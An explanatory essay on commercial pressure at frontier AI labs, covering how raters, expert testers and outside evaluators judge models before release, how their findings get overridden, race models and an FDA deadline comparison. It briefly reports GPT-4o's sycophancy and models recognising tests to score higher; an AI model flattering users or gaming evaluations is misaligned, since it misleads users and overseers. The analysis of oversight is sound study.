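# Release pressure at frontier AI labs and the overriding of rater and evaluator feedback

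## Who judges a model before release, and what overriding them means

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a lab releases a model or an update, people and automated tests check whether its answers are correct, whether users like it, and whether it could help someone do serious harm. Some of these judgments lead the lab to change the model or delay its release, and others have no effect. Critics of the industry, some of its employees and several plaintiffs in court say that commercial pressure, from rivals or the need for revenue, leads labs to release models despite objections.

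Alex Mahadevan, who directs MediaWise, a media-literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, made a cautious version of this claim in a Guardian article of 22 November 2025, saying there are "probably incentives to ship and scale over slow, careful validation". For the article, the Guardian interviewed about a dozen people paid to check the output of AI models. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* lists their complaints: unchecked biases, medical answers they were not qualified to assess, unclear instructions, a lack of training and unreasonably short deadlines.

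These workers can describe their own work first-hand, but they are not present when release decisions are made. Neither is Mahadevan, an outside expert who inferred managers' motives from the workers' complaints without observing the managers. His inference may well be right. Testing it requires tracing a finding from the person who makes it to the person who decides on the release, and the people who make findings hold very different positions.

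### The people and the tests

A *rater* scores or compares model outputs against written guidelines. Labs rarely employ raters directly. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. They found that "complex webs of contractors" employ these workers.

Much of what raters produce is used in training. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the lab rates them with *reward signals*, scores that make some kinds of response more likely in future and others less likely. Raters' comparisons are a common source of these scores. A rater who notices something alarming therefore usually contributes one score among a great many, and has no say in whether the model is released.

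OpenAI published that post on 2 May 2025, days after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update because of *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. The post describes in unusual detail how a candidate model went from training to release.

*Offline evaluations* came first in OpenAI's list. They score a model on a fixed set of test prompts, without live users. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Fixed tests cover only risks that someone has already thought of, and models can recognise the pattern of a test and adjust their answers to score higher. OpenAI described these known weaknesses again in December 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI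 виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026).

*Expert testers* are lab employees or invited specialists who use a model before release and describe in words what seems wrong. OpenAI called this stage the "vibe check". Its testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Their job was to notice what automated tests and user trials might miss.

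*Safety evaluations* checked whether the model met the company's safety standard. For the most capable models, OpenAI also looked for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to create biological weapons. It added *red teaming*, in which testers inside and outside the company try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour.

OpenAI ran the *A/B test* last, once it thought the candidate was probably an improvement. In an A/B test, some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the lab compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

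These checks did not carry equal weight. A finding is *launch-blocking* if a lab's own rules require the lab to stop a release until the problem is resolved. In May 2025, OpenAI treated its safety evaluations, which dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, as launch-blocking. It also tested answers about suicide and health, but did not state whether a bad result would hold up a launch. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident falsehood) more to track overall progress than to block launches. It had no deployment test for sycophancy. Expert testers who disliked a model's manner could give advice, but the people deciding could decline it without breaking any rule. OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked, and promised to make behaviour problems launch-blocking too.

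*Third-party evaluators* are outside organisations that test a model before or after its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines their assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about critical capabilities and safeguards. Under this definition, outside evaluators supply evidence, but the lab still decides. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given outside evaluators early checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) of o3 as well as the final candidates. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in *system cards*, the documents in which labs describe a released model's safety tests.

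The terms of access shape what such a group can find and what it can tell the public. METR (2026) said at the start of its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. By then the lab may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst risks arise during internal use.

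OpenAI has since given some evaluators more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 it signed agreements offering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to training checkpoints, source code and the researchers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It also argues that the agreements give less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Within three weeks, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

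### How a finding gets lost

A finding can fail to affect a release in four ways, and people who complain that a lab "ignored feedback" may mean any of them.

If their work is too rushed, raters may never give negative feedback, so there is nothing to suppress. For example, a rater with only a few minutes to check a medical answer might pass an error that they would have caught with more time.

Averaging scores may hide a rater's warning. If nine of ten raters give an answer 5 out of 5, and the tenth, a nurse, gives it a 1 because the suggested dose is dangerous, the mean is still 4.6. The warning is still in the data, but anyone who reads only the mean will miss it.

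Decision-makers may see an evaluator's warning and still release the model because another result looks good. By OpenAI's account, this happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, and the company launched it.

A manager may overrule evaluators without having any contrary evidence about the model. The manager may accept that the problem they reported is real, or never look into it, and release the model anyway because of a deadline, a budget or a promise to a customer.

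An *override*, in the strict sense, is a decision to go ahead with a release or test despite an evaluator's unresolved finding against it. Outweighing and overruling are overrides, but rushing and averaging are not, because no decision-maker knowingly set the finding aside. Someone still chose the deadline or chose to report the mean, and commercial pressure can influence those choices earlier and less visibly than it influences a launch decision. A lab could therefore have no overrides on record because its evaluators never had time to find many problems.

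The line between outweighing an evaluator's feedback and overruling it is also somewhat blurry, because a person still chooses which metric to trust. The distinction depends on whether that person had a reason to think the evaluator was mistaken or a reason to go ahead regardless.

The word "feedback" is ambiguous because it covers at least three groups who want different things. Raters apply guidelines that someone else wrote, expert testers apply professional judgment, and users click on what pleases them. OpenAI has conceded that users' clicks can favour more agreeable responses. A lab can therefore override its expert testers *because* it is listening to its users. It is too simple to say that the lab disregarded human judgment in such a case, since it followed its users' approval despite its testers' doubts.

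### How strong the evidence is

Release decisions happen in private, and what outsiders know about them comes mainly from four kinds of source.

The strongest evidence is a company's admission of its own mistake. Companies usually have reason to keep quiet about their errors, so when OpenAI wrote that launching the GPT-4o update was "the wrong call", there was little reason to doubt that testers had raised concerns and that the company had gone ahead anyway. But the company also chooses how to explain its mistake. OpenAI's post attributes the decision to positive signals from users and does not discuss competitors or growth.

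Internal documents that reporters have seen come next, and they are especially useful because they were written before the outcome was known. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) drew on messages viewed by the New York Times in which two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Reports of this kind often mix documents with recollection. In DT Next's reprint of the article, the account of the warnings is based on the messages, while the claim that no additional security protocols followed is based on the word of the employees, whom the reporters do not name. The full correspondence is not public, so readers also depend on what the reporters chose to include.

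Anonymous accounts are weaker because nobody outside the newsroom can check who is speaking or what grudge they may hold, though having several sources helps. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the matter. But a claim in an article may rest on only a few of the people interviewed for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. Four of them were the source for the claim that users were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI released in April 2025. One member of the team responsible for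 ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that version off, and OpenAI's own post broadly confirms this.

Allegations in lawsuits rank last as evidence because a complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that Altman moved up GPT-4o's original 2024 launch to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyer promised evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected, writing in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the family "expect to be able to submit" it. Lawsuits can also make the evidence look more extensive than it is. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week, and it quotes an unnamed employee in support. If that quote comes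 from earlier press coverage, the suit adds no second witness.

Sworn testimony is rarer and should rank near the top as evidence, because witnesses face cross-examination and penalties for lying. Not all of it points towards overrides. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes trial testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

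This ordering applies to whether something happened, and it can change when the question is why. An admission written a week after a public embarrassment may be excellent evidence of the decision but poor evidence of the motive. An email giving a colleague a reason on the day of the decision may be better evidence of the motive than any later statement.

### From an override to its cause

When a lab releases a model against an expert tester's advice, it may be responding to commercial pressure, or its decision-makers may honestly believe the other evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Their concerns were vague, while the offline scores were good and a user trial was favourable. A lab with no investors or rivals might have made the same mistake.

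Withholding a model also harms users if the new version fixes faults in the old one. Staff can also disagree about values. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a dispute inside OpenAI that began in 2020 over Replika, an AI companion app that used the company's technology. Some employees thought the arrangement was risky for vulnerable people. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted, a position that favors revenue but that someone can hold without considering revenue.

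The public record is also skewed toward overrides that ended badly. When a lab dismisses a tester's worry and the worry turns out to be groundless, no newspaper investigates and no one sues. Nobody can therefore calculate from the known cases alone how often labs dismiss warnings, or how often they are right to do so.

An override is evidence of commercial pressure only to the extent that the pressure made it more likely. Useful evidence of this includes a launch date fixed before the test results arrived, a schedule that changed when a competitor announced something, or a written reply to a safety concern that cites a deadline. A record of the same lab holding back a model over a similar finding when little money was at stake would also help.

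Even good documents may not show why a lab overrode an expert tester. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for its product team. A company spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that OpenAI watches this figure "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable view of quality, but returning users are also the ones who pay. When a lab gives such a figure more weight than a tester's objection, believing the product is good and wanting to sell more of it are both reasons for the same decision, and the people who made it may not know which one moved them.

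## What a lab gains and risks by releasing early

One can work out the incentive facing the people who approved a release without knowing their motives. Suppose a model is ready to launch and its evaluators ask for T more weeks of validation. For each week it does not wait, the lab gains g from subscriptions, business contracts and customers who would otherwise go to a rival. The extra validation has probability p of catching a serious flaw, which the lab would then fix. If the lab launches with the flaw, it loses L in refunds, lawsuits and departing customers, and other people lose E.

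A lab that counts only its own gains and losses will wait if pL is greater than gT, while one that also counts the harm to other people, E, will wait if p(L + E) is greater than gT.

These two rules can lead to opposite decisions. In an invented example, g is $50 million, T is four weeks, p is 5%, L is $1 billion and E is $5 billion. Waiting costs the lab $200 million and saves it an expected $50 million, so the lab releases early. If harm to others is also counted, waiting saves an expected $300 million, which is more than it costs.

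With the same figures, a lab will wait if p is above 20% when it considers only itself, or above about 3.3% when it considers everyone. Between those values, managers can believe an evaluator's warning completely and still ship. If an expert tester persuades them that p is 15% rather than 5%, the lab's expected saving from waiting rises to $150 million, which is still less than $200 million.

The lab in this example has no rival and would still ship, because most of the harm falls on other people. Competition can raise g. If a rival's launch doubled it to $100 million, waiting would cost $400 million, and the lab would wait only if p were above 40%. Even the rule that counts everyone's losses would seem to favour shipping, but that would be misleading, because money that one lab takes from another is not a gain to society. Managers can also shorten T, as OpenAI reportedly did when it cut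 the time for safety testing, but shorter validation is usually less likely to catch problems.

### Racing against other labs

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition affects precautions when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

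A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds a risk ε of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

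The other two cases in the paper give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are more careful. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses safety Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses s = 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

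The formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. Armstrong and colleagues show that this always holds in the top and bottom rows, but it can fail in the middle row when μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Ignorance is always safest. Public information is usually the most dangerous, but it can be safer than private information when both μ and e are low.

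The paper models a race in a very simplified way. It acknowledges leaving out uncertain information about capabilities, enmity that differs between teams, and change over time. It also has a single winner and a single prize, while labs release models every few months and can withdraw them. In the model, a disaster gives every team zero, which implies, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, that it affects all firms equally. That may be right for a catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI, but it is wrong for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, since the lab that released it will lose more than its rivals. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, developers that skip precautions move faster and save money, but any disaster wipes out only their own earnings.

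Whether danger can slow a race depends largely on who bears it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe harms every racer, whichever one causes it, and the winner gains a large advantage. Because the catastrophe would harm a racer equally whether it went first or second, it doesn't affect that choice, and racers deploy early however bad the catastrophe would be.

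*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a less bleak result. It starts from a call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and can respond to each other. Here a greater hazard favours slowing down, as do faster progress in safety and more patience. But at intermediate levels of hazard, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, and the firms could end up in either, depending on what each expects of the other.

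Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made teams safer, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and have no agreement to keep, whereas a firm that holds back in return for its rival's restraint needs to see that the rival is holding back too. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the 2013 paper that labs should keep their progress secret.

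### How long a lead lasts

Frontier labs publish benchmark scores and are often close in capability, so their situation resembles the public-information case with a small Δ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines measures of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

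According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A four-week delay like the one in the invented example would take up more than half of that time.

These figures probably overstate the pressure from rivals, however, because a model can lose the lead to its own successor. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has the top score for seven weeks, from 5 March 2026 until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passes it on 23 April. The margins can also be tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that June, scores 161.00, while the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. Few customers would notice such a small difference, and fewer would switch because of it.

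The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. At least on this index, an American lab that waits four weeks is therefore much more likely to be overtaken by another American lab than by a Chinese one.

Growth targets can raise g even when no rival is close. Companies often report annualised revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year. A launch that brings in $50 million a week adds $2.6 billion to that figure. If a lab is negotiating with investors or preparing to go public, a few weeks' delay could lower the figure investors use to value it, even though the sales would still come later.

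*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Exposure is what a careful lab loses if its rivals are careless, and advantage is what a lab gains by being careless while its rivals are careful. Both are parts of g. A lab is more likely to underinvest in safety when they are large and when it does not trust its rivals to hold back. Short leads increase exposure. Clauses that let a lab relax its safety rules when a rival does are partly a response to that exposure.

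But labs can misjudge these conditions. The same paper warns against focusing on relative gains and losses at the expense of absolute ones, and against overestimating how much developers' interests conflict. If managers at two labs each wrongly think the other is about to launch, both may rush, and each launch will then seem to confirm the other lab's fear.

### Reasons to wait, and reasons not to

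Reputation gives a lab a selfish reason to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers who share the market's income in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips precautions may be found out, in which case it earns nothing. If skipping them doubles its speed, then against a careful rival it takes two-thirds of each round's income instead of half, unless it is found out. Ignoring the cost of the precautions and the final prize for winning the race, skipping them raises its expected income only if the chance of being found out is below one in four. So a lab's behaviour will depend partly on whether outsiders can detect what it skipped.

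Business customers may strengthen this effect. A bank that builds a service on a lab's model needs it to work reliably, and one bad release might lead the bank to move elsewhere a contract worth several years' income, which raises L. Business customers can also raise g if the lab has promised them a new model by a certain date.

Liability moves some of E into L, because the lab has to compensate people it harms. In the invented example, the lab would wait at p = 5% only if L exceeded $4 billion, so courts would have to make it pay more than $3 billion of the $5 billion that others lose. Lawsuits may well recover less than that. Victims may not know that a model contributed to their injury, or may be unable to prove it, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Managers may also give less weight to a judgment that could be years away.

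Delaying a better model also has a downside for users, who are left with the old one. Let b be the value they lose each week, beyond what they would have paid. A lab that counted everyone's interests would wait only if p(L + E) were greater than (g + b)T. In the example, shipping becomes the better choice once b is slightly more than $25 million a week. Since nobody can measure b or E very precisely, people can disagree about a particular release without either side being greedy or careless.

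Some also argue that labs should release gradually because real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Users far outnumber evaluators and try things evaluators never thought of. If a lab starts with a small share of users and watches closely, it can fix or withdraw the model before most people encounter the fault.

Using the invented figures, suppose the lab gives the model to 5% of its users for four weeks instead of testing it privately, and that sales and harm both scale with the number of users. The lab forgoes $190 million in sales and the expected harm is $15 million, for a total of $205 million, while private testing costs $200 million. Gradual release is then slightly worse if live use catches only the flaws that private tests would have caught. But if live use has even a 1% chance of revealing another flaw of the same size, the expected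 saving is an additional $57 million, which makes gradual release much better. The case for gradual release therefore depends on live use finding different flaws, which is often plausible.

The case for gradual release is weaker for harms that do not scale with the number of users. A single malicious person among the first 5% of users could carry out a serious cyberattack, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo it. The lab also has to look for the right problem, and OpenAI did not when it tried the GPT-4o update on some of its users. Gradual release justifies launching with a known uncertainty only if someone is measuring the problem that worried the testers and has the authority to stop the release.

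### Drugs approved just before a deadline

These claims are hard to test directly on AI labs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the 2024 resignations of OpenAI safety researchers as evidence that labs trade safety for speed, but the researchers' stated concerns cannot show how much worse the released models were. Medicine has better data because regulators record both when they approve a drug and what goes wrong afterwards.

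Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide on most applications within a fixed time. In a 2008 study, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted how many the FDA later withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, its strongest safety label.

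The first version gave rates of 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others. The FDA pointed out mistakes, and Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency's records also had gaps. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Those rates represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few cases could change the ratio between the rates considerably.

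The FDA also objected that it could not replicate the original numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The article reported that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, had said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's group had put only 28% of its drugs in that category, which suggests that the two sides were counting differently. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, rejected the idea that deadlines forced bad approvals. "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," CTV News quoted her as saying, and she added that the agency could always refuse.

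*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) later addressed some of these doubts. It first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not cluster in the months where the deadlines would later fall. Under a six-month deadline for priority drugs, the approval rate among drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the surge in approvals moved with it. This is good evidence that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions.

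They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, among other things. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs.

Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause trouble later, which could also explain the result. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, some of which had taken even longer. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied informal deadlines and found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects, including deaths, and there is no obvious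 reason why difficult drugs should be ready just before a holiday. Both studies are observational, so they cannot rule out every hidden difference between the drugs.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest a mechanism that should also worry AI labs. Everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the penalty follows quickly, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. In the delay calculation, gT is similarly visible and immediate, and pL is a guess about the future. They also found signs that deadlines left less time for the last stage of review, when the FDA settles warnings and plans for managing risk. Even so, they acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got new drugs sooner.

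The comparison with AI is imperfect. The FDA does not profit from selling the drugs it approves, whereas a lab profits from its own release, so a deadline might distort a lab's judgment more than the FDA's. On the other hand, a lab can postpone a launch date it set itself, and it can often withdraw a faulty model within days, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

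## How time limits and changing rules weaken raters' judgments

A rater usually has minutes to judge a chatbot's answer, whereas the FDA's reviewers had months to judge a drug. On 11 September 2025, the Guardian published interviews with ten people who rated Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Their detailed accounts of the work show where a rating can go wrong.

### One rating task

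In a typical task, a rater reads a user's prompt and two responses, consults the guidelines, chooses the better response and scores both on qualities such as factual accuracy and sourcing. A second rater checks the work, and if the two disagree, they may meet to settle on one answer.

The workers told the Guardian that the time limit for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. The guidelines changed too fast for the workers to apply them. In consensus meetings, one rater sometimes pressed the other to change an answer.

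Halving the time limit more than halves the time for checking facts, because reading takes as long as before. Two 500-word responses take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves 26 minutes for checking under the old 30-minute limit and 11 under the new 15-minute limit, a cut of 58%.

Suppose the two responses make 20 factual claims, one of them false, and each claim takes two minutes to check. A rater can check 13 claims in 26 minutes but only five in 11 minutes. If the rater picks claims at random, the chance of finding the false one drops from 65% to 25%. An experienced rater would do better by starting with the claims that look doubtful, although a chatbot's false claims often look as plausible as its true ones.

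A second rater makes it more likely that someone finds the error, but this recovers none of the loss if the two must then agree and a rater who alone found the error gives way half the time. Suppose each has a 25% chance of finding the error and they work separately. The chance that at least one finds it is about 44%. Both find it 6.25% of the time and exactly one finds it 37.5% of the time, so after they agree, the error counts against the response in 6.25% + 18.75% = 25% of cases, the same as with one rater. This holds for any chance p, since p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p.

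Assuming that the rater who found the error gives way half the time is probably too pessimistic for plain facts, because that rater can show the other a source. The assumption is more realistic for judgments of tone, bias or harm, where there may be nothing to look up. After the meeting, the agreed rating also shows no trace of the dispute, which could have warned later readers of a problem.

### Who sets the clock

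In a survey of data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short for accurate work. One worker on Google projects had five minutes for each fact-check. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for freelance AI training, had to read, grade and comment on essay-length texts in about the same time.

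Some contractors enforced the limit through pay. A rater at Telus, another of Google's contractors, might have five minutes to review a three-hour video, and earned nothing for any time beyond that. Some Telus raters earned $14 an hour. If they took ten minutes to do such a task properly, their real wage for it would fall to $7 an hour.

Pay rules can also distort ratings in the other direction. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they couldn't. A worker running out of time therefore had a reason to label a borderline answer as misbehavior.

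In the survey report, a worker for Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, also gave a reason for the short limits. The worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters to bring their times down or lose their jobs, "because we don't have this project yet". If this one anonymous worker's memory is accurate, the pressure came from contractors competing for Google's business. Google could cause that pressure by choosing cheap and fast suppliers, even if nobody there decided to rush a fact-check before a launch.

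Older evidence suggests a link with competition between labs. Alba (2023) interviewed six Google contract workers for the Bloomberg report *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. They said that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year as the company raced against OpenAI. Documents that Bloomberg saw confirmed deadlines as short as three minutes, which is enough time to read 750 words but not to check them. No reason for the deadlines appeared in the documents, so the link to competition rests on what the workers inferred from the timing.

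In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard for the contractor Appen, warned Congress in a letter that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In June, Appen dismissed him and five colleagues, citing business conditions. They complained to the US labour board that Appen had punished them for organising, and they got their jobs back later that month.

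Stackhouse's estimates varied, but by each one he needed more than three times as long as he was given. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that raters could get two minutes for something that took 15. That September, Stackhouse (2023), in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, described having two or three minutes for tasks that took ten to verify. He also said that an automated system locked out slow raters, and that raters could be locked out for returning too many tasks unrated.

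When Bloomberg asked, Google disputed the claim about automated flags for slowness and said that its suppliers, as the employers, decided "hours and tasks assigned". Google may not have known every timer setting, but it bought the ratings and could have asked how long raters spent on them.

### When the guidelines change

Raters can also pass an error because they are following their guidelines. According to Alba, Google's 2023 guidelines instructed raters to look for misleading content using their own knowledge or a "quick web search", and did not require a "rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness. In one worked example, a response about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor error in the context of the question.

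That is reasonable for the date of a film. But the same workers also rated answers about state laws and medication, and another example in the instructions concerned doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone and presentation instead. If so, their good scores were not meant to show that an answer was accurate, and would mislead only people who read them that way.

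In December 2024, Google changed a more important rule, which had let GlobalLogic's raters skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they could not skip such prompts and had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they did not know. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required special consent. TechCrunch obtained the internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* compared the old and new wording.

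One contractor objected that he had thought skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google answered that the change need not affect accuracy, because raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is fair if the scores stay separate, since a history teacher can tell whether an answer about chemotherapy is well organised. But if the form also asks which of two answers is better overall, the teacher will probably choose the better-written one, and that choice will count as much as an oncologist's unless someone reads the note. The harm depends on what Google did with the notes, and its reply to Engadget did not mention them.

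Raters had also been able to skip tasks when time was short. A rater who runs out of time and isn't allowed to skip has to guess. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because they had too little time, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. The respondents worked for many contractors, so most of them may not have been subject to Google's rule.

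Frequent changes to instructions cause a different kind of error. A fact-checker in Florida told the survey's interviewers that instructions often went through three or four revisions in a row. Raters following different versions may rate the same answer differently, even if they would agree under the same instructions. The fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, but had no way to measure it.

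Confused raters had little help. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. If a contractor measures accuracy against an expected answer, a rater who has a good reason to disagree risks a lower score for saying so. Only 14% of the survey's respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

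When a lab changes what it will allow, raters' scores can change even if the model does not. The Guardian's interviewees said that guidelines were loosened in 2025 so that a model could repeat hate speech from a user's prompt. Google replied that its policy on hate speech had not changed. Both accounts may be true, because a company can keep a general policy and change the instructions for applying it. Repeating a slur can also be legitimate, for example when translating a historical document. But if raters stop marking such answers as violations, recorded violations will fall, and someone comparing the figures for two months could mistake this for an improvement in the model.

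### What research shows about hurried judgments

Studies of paid labelling support only part of the workers' case. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 30 people into three groups and asked them to identify the breed of dog in 250 photographs. The groups saw each photograph for a tenth of a second, one second or two and a half seconds. Everyone had passed an untimed test by identifying at least 27 of 30 dogs correctly. Extra viewing time made less difference as the limit grew, and a majority vote still produced good labels.

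So a tight limit can be harmless if the answer is on the screen, but a rater checking the dose of a drug has to look for it elsewhere. A majority vote will not help much if everyone was too rushed to look it up. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure. Cutting a limit from 30 minutes to 15 may therefore do less damage than cutting it from 15 to 5.

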